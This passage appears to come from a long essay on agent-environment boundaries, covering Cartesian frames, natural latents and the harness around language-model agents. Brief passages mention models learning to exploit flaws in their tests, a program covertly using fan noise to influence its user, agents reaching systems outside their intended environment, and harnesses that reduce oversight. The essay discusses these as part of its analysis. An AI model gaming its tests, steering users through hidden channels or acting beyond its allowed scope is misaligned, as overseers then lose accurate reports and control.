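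The top two rows of the umbrella table form a factorization in this sense because each of the four worlds appears exactly once, but the four-row matrix doesn't because each world appears twice. No matrix for an agent that has options and can see the weather is a strict factorization, because two different rows of a factorization never share an entry, so no row can match one option in the rain and another in the sun. If each world also recorded which of the four policies the agent had chosen, all eight entries would differ and the matrix would be a factorization, but the rain would no longer be observable.

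Both kinds of division can be thin or thick. A thin boundary puts everything either inside or outside. Real boundaries have some thickness, and *Boundaries vs Frames* treats the thick part as belonging to both sides. Suppose there are three squares in a row, each one of two colours. The inside is the left and middle squares, and the outside is the middle and right squares. Each side has four states, but only eight of the 16 pairs are possible, because the middle square must have the same colour in both. Once that colour is fixed, the left and right squares can vary independently.

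The middle square therefore screens off the two sides from each other, as a Markov blanket does, but this condition is about which combinations are possible, not how probable they are. Garrabrant uses the same idea to explain how such a boundary protects the inside, which keeps a kind of free will if outside facts can't control what happens there and keeps its privacy if inside facts don't leak out.

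The main argument for factorization is that the world doesn't come as a list of objects. Someone who starts from such a list has already decided how to divide the world at a small scale, and may have divided it wrongly. A list of physical objects often works well enough for a country or an animal, but not for a gene, a meme or an algorithm, none of which has a physical edge. A gene is in every cell of a body and in many bodies at once. Even an animal, considered as an agent, may extend beyond its skin if something in its environment is predicting what it will do. *Boundaries vs Frames* predicts that such "informational organisms" will become more powerful relative to physical ones, and that theories of agency will therefore increasingly need to describe them.

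Garrabrant had hoped to find one true factorization underlying all the others, but no longer expected it to be so simple. In the world of two squares, for example, one factorization uses the left and right squares, and the other uses the left square and whether the squares match. A finer factorization with all three facts as independent factors would need eight states, but this world has only four. A modeller may need both factorizations but can't combine them into a finer one.

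Critch agreed with these distinctions but not with the vocabulary. *Boundaries vs Frames* used "boundary" for a division of objects and "frame" for a division of states. In a comment, Critch objected that this terminology used four words (boundary, partition, frame, factorization) for two ideas, and left no general word for things like social boundaries, which are hard to express in terms of particles. He suggested "part" and "partition" for objects, "factor" and "factorization" for states, and "boundary" for both. He also proposed renaming Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations". Garrabrant accepted the general point but kept the name because the benefit of changing it seemed small.

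The disagreement was therefore mostly about terminology, since Critch's boundaries were never limited to physical surfaces. Garrabrant also conceded that the post neglected the direction of influence. A factorization of states separates two sides without showing which affects the other. The post was written before Critch made the distinction between active and passive boundaries central.

### What the matrix leaves out

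The framework assumes that agents have choices. As Shah puts it, a frame models what agency looks like "from the inside", so it doesn't apply directly to deterministic physical laws. In Conway's Game of Life, a given starting grid has exactly one future, so the matrix has one row and one column. A modeller could add rows by treating the possible starting patterns of a block of cells as the block's options. But the person who sets up the grid, not the block, chooses the pattern.

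Having a frame also doesn't show that something is an agent. Shah gives a deliberately unnatural example in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if only one does and cool if neither does. The atmosphere can prevent a hot world by not trapping sunlight, and can ensure that the world is at least neutral by trapping it, although it controls neither property. All the definitions apply, but nobody thinks the atmosphere is an agent. The definition also allows the rows and columns to be swapped, which makes the weather the agent and the person with the umbrella its environment. Cartesian frames therefore don't help the observer in the previous section decide whether a thermostat is an agent.

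Cartesian frames also lack probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues list these as future work, along with a theory of utility, and without them frames can't be used to describe an agent as maximising expected utility. The lack of probabilities also makes control and observation all-or-nothing. A meteor with a one-in-a-billion chance of striking removes as much control as one that is almost certain to strike. A forecast that is right 99% of the time doesn't make rain observable, because in some column the forecast is wrong and the agent leaves its umbrella at home on a wet day.

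Finally, the matrices become enormous as the agent makes more observations and choices. The umbrella agent has two acts and can distinguish two kinds of weather, so its matrix has $2^2=4$ rows. With two acts and 10 distinguishable observations, the matrix has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ rows, one for each way of assigning an act to every observation. If the agent then makes another such observation and another choice, its second act can depend on 100 possible pairs of observations, which gives $2^{10}\times 2^{100}$ policies, or about $10^{33}$. Deleting duplicate rows doesn't help if the policies lead to different worlds. Nobody could write out such a matrix for a real program, so frames are useful for reasoning about small examples and proving general facts, but not for calculating what a particular system will do.

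### The self-editing program and its user

Suppose the self-editing program can propose a change to one of its files, and the change takes effect only if the user approves. If we model the program or the user alone as the agent, that agent can prevent the change by withholding the proposal or the approval, but can't ensure it. If we model the two together as one agent, it can do both, so it controls whether the file changes. Whether an agent here controls its own code therefore depends on where we draw the boundary. But the program and the user are each multiplicative subagents of the pair, so a modeller can keep all three descriptions without mistakenly merging the program and the user.

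Frames can also model a program that is able to delete the file it needs to start. Suppose the program has two steps left. At the first step, it can delete the file, which stops it for good. If it is still running at the second step, it can write a report or not. This gives four policies, but the two that begin by deleting the file lead to the same world, so only three distinct options remain. AIXI would still count keystrokes after the deletion as choices, but the frame does not. If the disk might fail before the program ever runs, however, the frame gains a column like the meteor's, and the program controls nothing unless the modeller assumes the disk won't fail.

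If identical copies of the program run on two laptops and receive the same input, a modeller who divides the world into laptops treats one copy as part of the other's environment. The matrix then includes worlds in which one copy saves a file and the other doesn't, which can't happen if both machines are working properly. A modeller who treats the algorithm as the agent gets a matrix with one column and two rows, "both save" and "neither saves". This agent has no location, and a list of chips can't specify it exactly.

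The level of detail affects what the program can observe. Suppose it can run its tests before deciding whether to edit a file, and each test run adds a line to a log. If the worlds record the log, the program can't observe whether its tests would pass, because it has no option that depends on the result and leaves the log unchanged. The program can observe whether they would pass if the modeller leaves out the log. Leaving it out does no harm as long as nothing else depends on it. But if the user reads the log and stops approving edits when she sees too many test runs, the modeller has left out something that helps to predict what she will do.

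## A program on a laptop: the boundary as a summary of detail

John Wentworth, who defended Markov blankets against Demski's objection about moving cells, explains the agent-environment boundary through omissions like leaving out the program's log. He argues that a full physical description of a laptop or a brain contains no well-defined inputs or outputs, and so no boundary. The boundary exists only in a high-level model that leaves out most of the detail.

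Wentworth judges a high-level model by how well its summaries screen off distant parts of the world from one another. For example, once you know each star's total mass, momentum and centre of mass, you can learn almost nothing more about the plasma in one star by studying the swirling plasma in a distant one. An astronomer can therefore treat each star as a point.

### A script that prints 63

Wentworth's example is a two-line script that sets $x$ to 12 and prints $5x+3$. The user sees 63 on the screen. While the script runs, each transistor in the laptop has a particular voltage and each register holds a particular value, but the user can't see these from her chair. Air molecules, cables and other noisy things between her and the laptop wipe out almost all information about individual voltages. Noise also prevents the laptop from detecting the positions of individual molecules in distant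 objects.

To see why the 63 survives and the voltages don't, suppose that every signal from the laptop passes through ten noisy stages, each of which reverses it 10% of the time. Someone trying to tell whether a single voltage is high or low will be right only about 55% of the time. But if the laptop shows whether a result is odd or even by making 1,000 pixels all light or all dark, and the noise affects each pixel independently, the majority of the pixels will be right more than 99.9% of the time.

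Wentworth defines the laptop's output as the summary of everything about the laptop that is relevant to the rest of the world, and its input as the summary of everything in the rest of the world that is relevant to the laptop. The source code specifies how the output should depend on the input, and engineers build compilers, operating systems and chips to make the physical machine match it. Programmers call it a leaky abstraction when something about the running program other than the specified output becomes visible from outside. A user who opened the case and measured the voltages would see things that the source code doesn't describe.

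If the script is an AI program, the laptop's output becomes the agent's actions and its input becomes the agent's observations. This looks like the usual Cartesian loop, but with a broader definition of input. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* counts a psychedelic mushroom as violating the boundary because it changes how someone thinks as well as what she perceives. Taken literally, Wentworth's definition makes the mushroom's chemistry part of her input, since it is relevant to what she does. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in the laptop's memory is an input for the same reason.

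### Inputs the agent doesn't know exactly

In AIXI's model, the agent receives exactly the percept that the environment sends. Wentworth's model has noise between what is sent and what is received. If the user types "delete the draft" and a faulty keyboard drops the last letter, the input is still "delete the draft", because inputs describe the environment. The program receives "delete the draf" and has to infer its input, so an agent in this model can be uncertain about its own inputs.

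One could avoid this by defining the input as whatever data reach the agent. Wentworth objects that the high-level model contains only a summary of the environment, with nothing that corresponds to these data. One could also count the noise as part of the environment, but the modeller would then have to say exactly where the noise ends and the agent begins. Wentworth doubts that real agents have such a sharp boundary.

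He considers it an advantage that the model doesn't need a sharp edge on the sensory side. A person could begin at her eye, her photoreceptors or her optic nerve. All three carry mostly the same information about distant things, so they lead to much the same summary of the environment. Similarly, the laptop's agent could begin at the keyboard, the cable or the memory that stores incoming text. If each of the two steps between them corrupts one character in a million, a 1,000-character message has only about a 0.2% chance of changing on the way.

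This doesn't contradict Jiang's results about the Atari player. In that case, shrinking the image can erase a bullet, so the data before and after shrinking lead to different summaries. Moving the boundary is harmless only if it doesn't cross a step that discards something important.

Wentworth thinks outputs have a sharper definition, because the high-level model does contain them. An agent's outputs are whatever it treats as its own choice when it plans. This still leaves some freedom in what counts as an output. For example, a driver may count her car as part of herself while she is driving it, and then she chooses where the car goes, not how her hands move.

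### Summaries that different observers share

Wentworth's account doesn't yet explain why two modellers should find the same summary. He and David Lorell have since developed a theory of this, based on what they call natural latents. A latent is a quantity that a modeller introduces to explain what she observes, such as the bias of a die. Suppose she divides her observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets these conditions, at least approximately:

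$$X_1\perp X_2\mid\Lambda,\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\leq\epsilon,\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\leq\epsilon$$

The condition on the left, called mediation, requires the two parts to be independent once $\Lambda$ is known. The other two make up the redundancy condition, which requires each part to determine $\Lambda$ on its own. $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after you see $X_1$. For example, the colour of a bicycle in a photograph meets the redundancy condition if any small patch of the bicycle's frame reveals it.

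Mediation ensures that the summary includes everything the parts share, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Alice draws a picture with random green and purple lines and sends Bob only the green ones. Bob adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are then a natural latent for the two pictures. If the summary also included Alice's purple lines, it would still screen off the pictures from each other, but nobody could recover it from Bob's picture.

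A Markov blanket doesn't have to meet the redundancy condition. In the earlier chain of inside, blanket and outside, where neighbours differed 10% of the time, someone who sees only the inside has about 0.47 out of a possible 1 bit of uncertainty about the blanket.

The noise in Wentworth's account of the laptop causes the same difficulty. If the program can't tell exactly what the user typed, the user's message fails the redundancy condition. The text that arrived also fails it, because the user can't tell exactly what the program received. Neither is an exact natural latent, although both come close if errors are rare. Errors are rare in computers because engineers add error correction. Sending each bit three times and taking the majority reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8%. An animal's senses have no exact message to restore, so its boundary is likely to be less sharp.

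### Translating between two models

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be sure that she could work out her latent from Bob's, whatever latent he uses. They assume that Alice and Bob divide their observations into the same two parts, make the same predictions about them, and each have a latent that screens off one part from the other. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure if and only if her latent is natural.

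A natural latent is enough because Bob's latent carries all the information the two parts share. Each part determines Alice's latent, so her latent is part of that shared information, and Bob's latent determines it. The redundancy condition, that each part determines Alice's latent, is also necessary. Suppose Bob uses $X_1$ as his latent. This screens off $X_1$ from $X_2$, because once you know $X_1$, learning $X_2$ adds nothing about it. Alice must therefore be able to work out her latent from $X_1$. Bob could also have used $X_2$, so she must be able to work it out from $X_2$ too.

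Suppose $X_1$ is the laptop's memory after the script has run, and $X_2$ is the notebook in which the user wrote down the result. Several different scripts might have run, but the laptop has affected the notebook only through the result. The result is then a natural latent. An engineer who models the laptop in full detail may use the contents of its memory as her latent, but she can work out the result from them. If the user forgets to write anything down, the memory and the notebook share no information, and the natural latent is empty.

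*Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents these conditions as a way to connect the concepts inside a neural network to a person's own. This matters because people's goals are usually about high-level things. The user, for example, wants a working project rather than any particular pattern of voltages.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that different minds already share many concepts. As evidence, they note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples and that engineers can often merge separately trained neural networks. AI systems, at least, may also share concepts for the less general reason that they learn from text and pictures people made. It is harder to tell whether a very different kind of observer would also separate the laptop from its surroundings.

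The theory also requires a single summary to cover all the parts. Suppose the program shows text to the user and sends other data to a server. The laptop and the user share the text, but the server never receives it, so the text isn't a natural latent for all three. A more general theory called condensation allows a separate latent for each group of parts. The laptop could then share one latent with the user and another with the server.

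### A thousand flips of a coin

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and a modeller puts 500 flips on each side of a boundary. As with the die, the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. It meets the redundancy condition only approximately, because neither side reveals the exact bias. If the coin is close to fair, the typical error of an estimate from 500 flips is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{500}}\approx0.022$$

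If the modeller moves ten flips from one side to the other, the error becomes 0.0221 on the side with 510 flips and 0.0226 on the side with 490. The summary barely changes, so over this range it does well on the test of moving the boundary. But a side with only one flip gives very little information about the bias, and Wentworth and Lorell note that two flips in total are too few for any good natural latent.

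Unlike the bias, the exact number of heads fails the mediation condition, even though the modeller can simply count it. If she knows there were 500 heads in total and sees 260 on one side, she can infer that there were exactly 240 on the other. Knowing that the bias is 0.5 wouldn't let her do this. Wentworth and Lorell describe an extreme version with a die, in which the exact frequencies and all the rolls but one reveal the missing roll. A good summary has to leave out the last digits of the count, and they warn that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve this point.

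A summary can also be too coarse. In Wentworth and Lorell's calculation, Carol flips the coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner. But the winner doesn't screen off the batches from each other, because the second batch will probably have more heads if heads won the first with 900 flips than if heads won with 600.

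It is also hard to judge how good an approximate natural latent is. An older version of the theory has a looser redundancy condition, which requires only that each side reveal about as much about the latent as both sides together. For the nearly fair coin, using all 1,000 flips instead of one side's 500 reduces the typical error from 0.022 to 0.016, which adds about half a bit of information about the bias. More flips make the estimates more precise, but both sides together still reveal about half a bit more than either side alone, because doubling the data always adds about that much.

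In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a latent meets the looser conditions with a small error, another latent meets the strict ones with an error at most about nine times as large. They later reported a fatal flaw in the proof. In August 2026 a new, computer-checked proof established a similar result with a factor of 1,771, which further work reduced to 96. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is around 2.

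Even with a factor of 96, the theorem's bound is useless for the coin. The half-bit errors on the two sides add up to 1 bit, so the theorem allows a total error of up to 96 bits. But if every bias was equally likely at the start, an empty summary would have an error of only about 3.4 bits, because that is all the information the two sides share.

### A system that depends on one flip

Now suppose a lamp on the second side lights up if flip 137, on the first side, came up heads. The bias no longer screens off the two sides from each other. If the coin is fair, someone who knows only the bias will guess the lamp's state correctly half the time, but someone who also sees flip 137 will always be right.

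The modeller could add flip 137 to the summary, which works because the lamp records the flip, so both sides now determine it. She could instead count the lamp as part of the first side, and then the bias would be enough again. What the summary must contain therefore depends on where she draws the boundary, even though it barely changed when she moved ten ordinary flips. In the laptop, the counterpart of flip 137 might be a bit in memory that controls whether a door is locked. A summary that keeps only averages over many bits would omit the bit that matters most to someone outside.

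### Observers who almost agree

The translation theorem assumes that the observers make exactly the same predictions about the two parts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows what can go wrong if their predictions differ slightly. In its example, a million random bits go into a channel and a million bits come out. Alice is nearly certain that the channel works perfectly, while Bob is nearly certain that it is broken and that its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's theory a probability of $2^{-50}$, or about one in a quadrillion.

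Alice's natural latent contains all million bits, while Bob's is empty. Yet their predictions differ by only about 50 bits on the standard measure of difference between probability distributions. If the first 50 bits came out unchanged, Bob would think the channel was about as likely to work as not. If the channel connects the laptop to a server, Alice will draw a boundary with a million bits crossing it, and Bob will draw one with nothing crossing it.

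In the comments on the post, one reader argued that concepts should behave this way, since a single short paper can change how a scientist divides up a system. The reader suggested that someone with two theories would normally find a separate summary for each and then weigh the theories against each other. I find this convincing, because Alice and Bob already agree on what the summary would be if the channel worked and what it would be if it didn't.

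The post also offers a partial fix, which constructs each person's latent by randomly redrawing each end of the channel given the other. Alice's and Bob's latents still differ by about a million bits, but what the latents imply about the two ends differs by only about 100 bits on average. A later addition proves that this construction always works to some extent, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows, and the post calls it mediocre.

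### Details that noise doesn't hide

Wentworth's proposal starts from a low-level model of the whole world, with variables for things like voltages and the positions of molecules. Garrabrant's complaint that the world doesn't come with a list of objects applies here too. The modeller also has to say which variables belong to the laptop and which are far away. Someone who didn't already know about laptops would have to search through an enormous number of ways to group the variables.

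"Far away" is hard to define. Wentworth says that it need not mean physical distance and that a modeller can adjust what counts as far away to allow for sensitive instruments. But if something counts as far away only when it can't detect the details, then by definition faraway things depend only on the summary. The modeller could avoid this circularity by fixing the two regions first and then measuring how many bits leak between them, as Critch does with infiltration and exfiltration.

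Noise also hides a detail only from observers who get few chances to measure it. In the example with ten noisy stages, an observer could read a single voltage correctly 55% of the time. If the program repeats the same calculation 1,000 times and the noise is different each time, the majority of her readings will be right more than 99.9% of the time. The pixels survived because of the same arithmetic. If the voltage depends on part of a secret password, that part is now an output, although the script and the laptop haven't changed.

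The output therefore depends on who is observing and how capable they are. The user gets the number 63, while an eavesdropper with a good antenna and enough time may also get much of what is in memory. An AI system could make an old description of its surroundings wrong just by getting better at extracting weak signals, because details that used to be irrelevant to it would become inputs.

A program might also exploit a leak in the other direction. Suppose it learns that hard calculations make the fan louder and that the user stops work early when the fan is loud. If it uses this when it plans, the fan noise becomes one of its actions by Wentworth's criterion. A modeller who treated text as the only output would miss this action.

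Noise need not, as a matter of logic, hide a system's details from the rest of the world. Luke Schaeffer proved that in some cellular automata, the right arrangement of cells outside any finite region can transform the contents of that region in any way. Our world may often allow good summaries, but a modeller has to check this case by case.

### When the source code stops being a summary

You can learn everything about the laptop that matters to the user by reading the source code of the two-line script. With the self-editing program, reading the source code is enough only until the next edit. After that, you need the new files, and to predict those you need to know what the user typed, what the tests returned and which edits the program made.

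Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper suggests how to look for a longer-lasting summary. Some systems have one component that stays the same over a given period and another that changes so thoroughly that its starting state no longer matters. The unchanged component should then be an approximate natural latent between the system's states at the start and end of the period. In an ordinary program, the unchanged component is the source code, while the contents of working memory are replaced as the program runs.

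For the self-editing program, the answer depends on the length of the period. Suppose each file has a 5% chance of changing on any given day. A file then has a 95% chance of being unchanged tomorrow, but less than a 5% chance of staying unchanged for 60 days. The source code may be a good summary over an hour, but after two months the only unchanged parts may be the frozen language model, the user's aims and a few files.

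There may also be no good summary in between. If today's edits build on yesterday's, the old code changes but still matters. A bug from the first week might survive in altered form through a hundred rewrites. A modeller who left the bug out would miss something the early and late versions share, but she might not be able to recover its original form from the late version.

Self-editing also makes it unclear what counts as a leak. Suppose the program edits itself to print its private notes on the screen. The notes should have stayed hidden under the old source code, but they are ordinary output under the new code. Some programming languages restrict such changes so that programmers can predict what a program will do. In languages that let a program change its own source while it runs, anyone asking whether an abstraction is leaking has to specify which version of the code they mean.

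Edits can also preserve details that noise would otherwise wipe out. Suppose the program scores two possible edits at 0.70000 and 0.70001, and a rounding error of 0.00002 reverses their order. In an ordinary program, an error this small might disappear when the calculation ended, but here it determines which file the program saves and then runs from every day until something overwrites it.

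## Language-model agents: the model, its software and its tools

In 2026, the source code of a self-editing program explains only part of what the program does. Most of its ability comes from a large language model that the code calls many times an hour. The model usually runs on a company's servers, so its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, are not in the laptop's files.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a system that plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. A system that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent under this definition.

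In the loop, the model reads and writes text. Tools are pieces of code that do things like open a file, run a command or search the web. The harness is the software that connects the model to the tools. It writes the model's prompts, stores its memory, carries out its requests and ends the run. Some engineers call all or part of this software a scaffold.

Suppose the user asks the program to fix a failing login test. The harness assembles a prompt from her request, a list of tools and some notes from earlier sessions. The model replies with a request to open the test file. The harness checks that its rules allow this, opens the file, adds the contents to the prompt and calls the model again. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or the harness reaches its call limit.

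The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. As *Phronix* (2026) explains, it can use an earlier result only if the harness puts that result back into the prompt. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write one step as

$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c(s_t))$$

Here $s_t$ is everything the agent has stored at step $t$, and $c$ is the harness's rule for turning it into a prompt. The model, $\pi_\theta$, assigns a probability to each possible output, and $a_t$ is the output the computer samples.

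The same model can behave differently in two harnesses. Suppose a model always opens the file named in the latest error message. One harness keeps error messages in the prompt, so the agent opens the right file. Another cuts them to save space, so the agent has to guess. The model's mapping from prompts to outputs is the same in both, but the agent's policy is different.

The rest of the world also affects the model's next output only through the prompt, apart from hardware faults and changes to the weights. Few real systems have such a clean boundary, but the model inside it has no memory and can only write text. If the modeller extends the boundary to include the harness, the agent can remember and act, but a user or a backup tool can change its memory without going through its inputs.

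### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the interface between the model and the harness the "Cartesian cut". An agent's control can lie on either side of this cut. Control here includes goals, permissions, memory formats, stopping rules and recovery from errors. It is exogenous if it lies in the harness or in human institutions, and endogenous if the model has learned it.

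Control evolved before prediction. Even a bacterium steers towards food, and brains evolved prediction because it improved this kind of control. But language models first learn to predict text, and engineers then attach tools and rules that turn the predictions into actions. This works because human writing already records the results of control, such as working code, standard procedures and corrected mistakes. An agent would otherwise have to discover these by trial and error.

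The disadvantage is that everything has to pass through text that the harness can parse. If a model is only 60% sure that a command is safe, the harness can't use that estimate unless someone has built a way to report it. Small changes to the text's format can change the agent's behaviour. The text can also look more informative than it is, because a model's written reasoning may not be what caused its choice.

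The paper describes three paths for designers. A system that handles refunds could follow any of them. As a bounded service, it recommends a refund and a clerk decides whether to pay. As a Cartesian agent, it pays the refund itself, but the harness blocks payments above $100 and ends the run after three failed attempts. As an integrated agent, it uses what it has learned from the results of many cases to decide when to pay, when to ask for help and when to stop.

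| Path | Where control lies | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Mostly with people and institutions | People keep the authority to act, and still get plans, forecasts and checks | Bad or manipulative advice can steer people, who may stop checking it |
| Cartesian agents | Partly in the model, partly in the harness | Engineers can log and limit each step, and add tools without retraining | Behaviour depends on details of the harness, and errors build up over long tasks |
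| Integrated agents | Mostly in the model | The agent may recover better from disturbances and depend less on its harness | There are fewer places where anyone can inspect or block a decision |

The safety of a bounded service depends on the clerk's oversight, which she provides only if she is willing to disagree with the system. If she approves every recommendation without reading it, the system controls the refunds in practice. Integrated agents are still hard to build because they need a lot of experience acting in varied environments, which is expensive to collect.

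The three paths are regions of a continuum, and the paper leaves open which will work best. If Cartesian agents become reliable over long tasks regardless of the details of their harness, designers will have less reason to integrate them. If people learn to audit integrated agents, integration will reduce oversight less. The paper predicts that control will drift into models unless someone deliberately resists. It relies on arguments and other people's results and includes no new experiments.

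### How training moves control into the model

This drift can happen without any change to the interface. Suppose a harness runs the tests after every edit because the model outputs a test command after only 20% of its edits. The developers then train the model by reinforcement learning on whole coding tasks, rewarding it when the final code works. Runs with more testing catch more mistakes and receive more reward. Training therefore makes the model output the test command more often, until it does so after 95% of its edits.

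The tool, the request format and the harness rule are the same as before. Deleting the rule would once have reduced testing from 100% of edits to 20%, but now it would reduce testing only to 95%. Most of the control over testing has moved into the model's weights. The same can happen with choosing tools, keeping notes, recovering from errors and deciding when to stop.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also calls training "orthogonal" to the cut, because the cut exists whenever a harness enforces rules and the model receives them only as text, however developers trained the model. Training leaves this interface in place but makes fewer of the agent's decisions depend on the harness.

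Testing seems to be useful. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, agents that tested their code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving a task, with the harness, the programming language and the length of the run held constant. Where the odds would otherwise be even, that means a 67% chance of success instead of 50%. However, runs that are already going well may also be more likely to end with a test.

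A learned habit stays with the model in any harness, which makes the agent more robust, but the habit is also harder to oversee. A developer can read a stopping rule in the harness and change it in a minute, but to change a habit in the weights, she has to retrain the model and check whether the change worked. Rewarding outcomes can also teach a model to exploit flaws in its tests, a version of the problem with AIXI's reward channel.

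Models may also learn the conventions of a particular harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites results from Polar, a system for training models by reinforcement learning through an unmodified harness. One model gained 22.6 points when trained through Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, but only 0.6 points through Qwen Code, the model's own harness. The gain with Qwen Code may have been small because the model had already learned its conventions.

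### A cut inside the agent

The Cartesian cut is the interface between two pieces of software, the language model and its harness. The agent-environment boundary depends on what the modeller counts as the agent, so it coincides with the cut only if the modeller counts the language model alone. The agent's percepts are then prompts, and its actions are pieces of text. If the modeller counts the model and the harness together as the agent, the cut falls inside the agent, and the agent's actions are what the tools do.

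Suppose the model asks to delete a folder and the harness blocks the request. If the agent is only the model, it tried to delete the folder and its environment stopped it. If the agent includes the harness, it considered deleting the folder and didn't. A safety team counting attempted deletions would count one in the first case and none in the second, so its count depends on where it draws the agent's boundary.

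An agent can be Cartesian in one sense and not in the other. AIXI is the standard example of an agent outside its world, but an engineer would call it fully integrated because it has no harness and its policy makes every decision. A coding agent with a strong cut between model and harness may still run on the same laptop as the files it edits, where one bad edit can break the harness.

The harness doesn't determine how far an agent's actions reach, either. A list of tools limits what the model can request, but a single terminal command can affect anything the network allows. In several incidents in 2026, agents under test acted on systems outside the environment their designers had assumed. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a new model, describes an evaluation based on one of these incidents.

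### How much the harness changes a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for Astra under two harnesses on the same day. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

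Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At any one setting, the gap is between 36 and 81 percentage points:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

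Reasoning effort changes Astra's score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only about 3 points with the Provider Adapter. Someone who tested Astra only at low effort in the Standard harness would badly underestimate its ability. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes this kind of hidden ability as a safety risk, because a small repair to the harness can suddenly make an agent much more capable.

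OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and summarised long histories. Under the official harness, the model had to work out the game again after every move, from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support the finding.

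ARC Prize now reports scores from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, which makes comparisons fairer, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developers designed for it. Using those features also reduces oversight somewhat, because ARC Prize can read Astra's notes but not the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

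Zhang and colleagues claim that, for long tasks and leading models of similar ability, the harness often affects scores at least as much as the model does. One of their examples is SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same standard harness, a range of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. These figures come from a vendor's leaderboard, and the comparison is between one model's gain and the range across six.

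Zhang and colleagues say their claim would be refuted by an experiment that varies both models and harnesses and finds more variation between the models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* comes close to this. Across 642 tasks, with three models and three harnesses, the task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. If half of all runs succeed, a model's success rate typically differs from the average by about 8 percentage points, and a harness's by about 3. The harness had a larger effect on token use. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens (word fragments) per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

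Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found that changing the harness altered pass rates by 0 to 8 percentage points but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Only the largest difference in pass rates was clearly distinguishable from chance. On investment-banking tasks, *BankerToolBench* (2026) similarly found that the harness had a modest effect on quality and a large effect on running time.

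Some models are much more sensitive to the choice of harness than others. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long multilingual tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's score varied by no more than 0.9 points across harnesses. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study in which changing the harness altered a model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants.

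Results from small tests of prompt format should be treated with caution. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 customer-service tasks. It scored 0.733 with structured tool calls and 0.533 with ReAct, a format that mixes written reasoning with actions. The difference was three tasks. But when the test with structured tool calls was repeated unchanged, the score rose to 0.867, a gain of two tasks, so the format may have mattered less than it seemed.

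These results suggest that a harness matters most when it leaves out something the model depends on, such as its earlier reasoning, and less when all the harnesses in a comparison provide the basics. A new harness changes the system, so the changes in score are real, unlike those in Jiang's Atari example. Only their explanation depends on where the agent ends. If the harness is part of the agent, the Provider Adapter made Astra a better player, whereas if the agent is the model alone, it gave the same player an easier environment.

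### Weights, a conversation or a product

Philosophers have also asked what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the main candidates. One is the model itself, defined by its weights. But the weights don't change during a conversation, and the same model can behave very differently in different contexts, which makes it hard to attribute one set of beliefs and desires to it.

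The hardware is a worse candidate, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can process many people's conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the hardware is. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the thread of the conversation itself. If a product switches to another model halfway through a conversation, Chalmers counts one individual, while Beckmann and Butlin count two.

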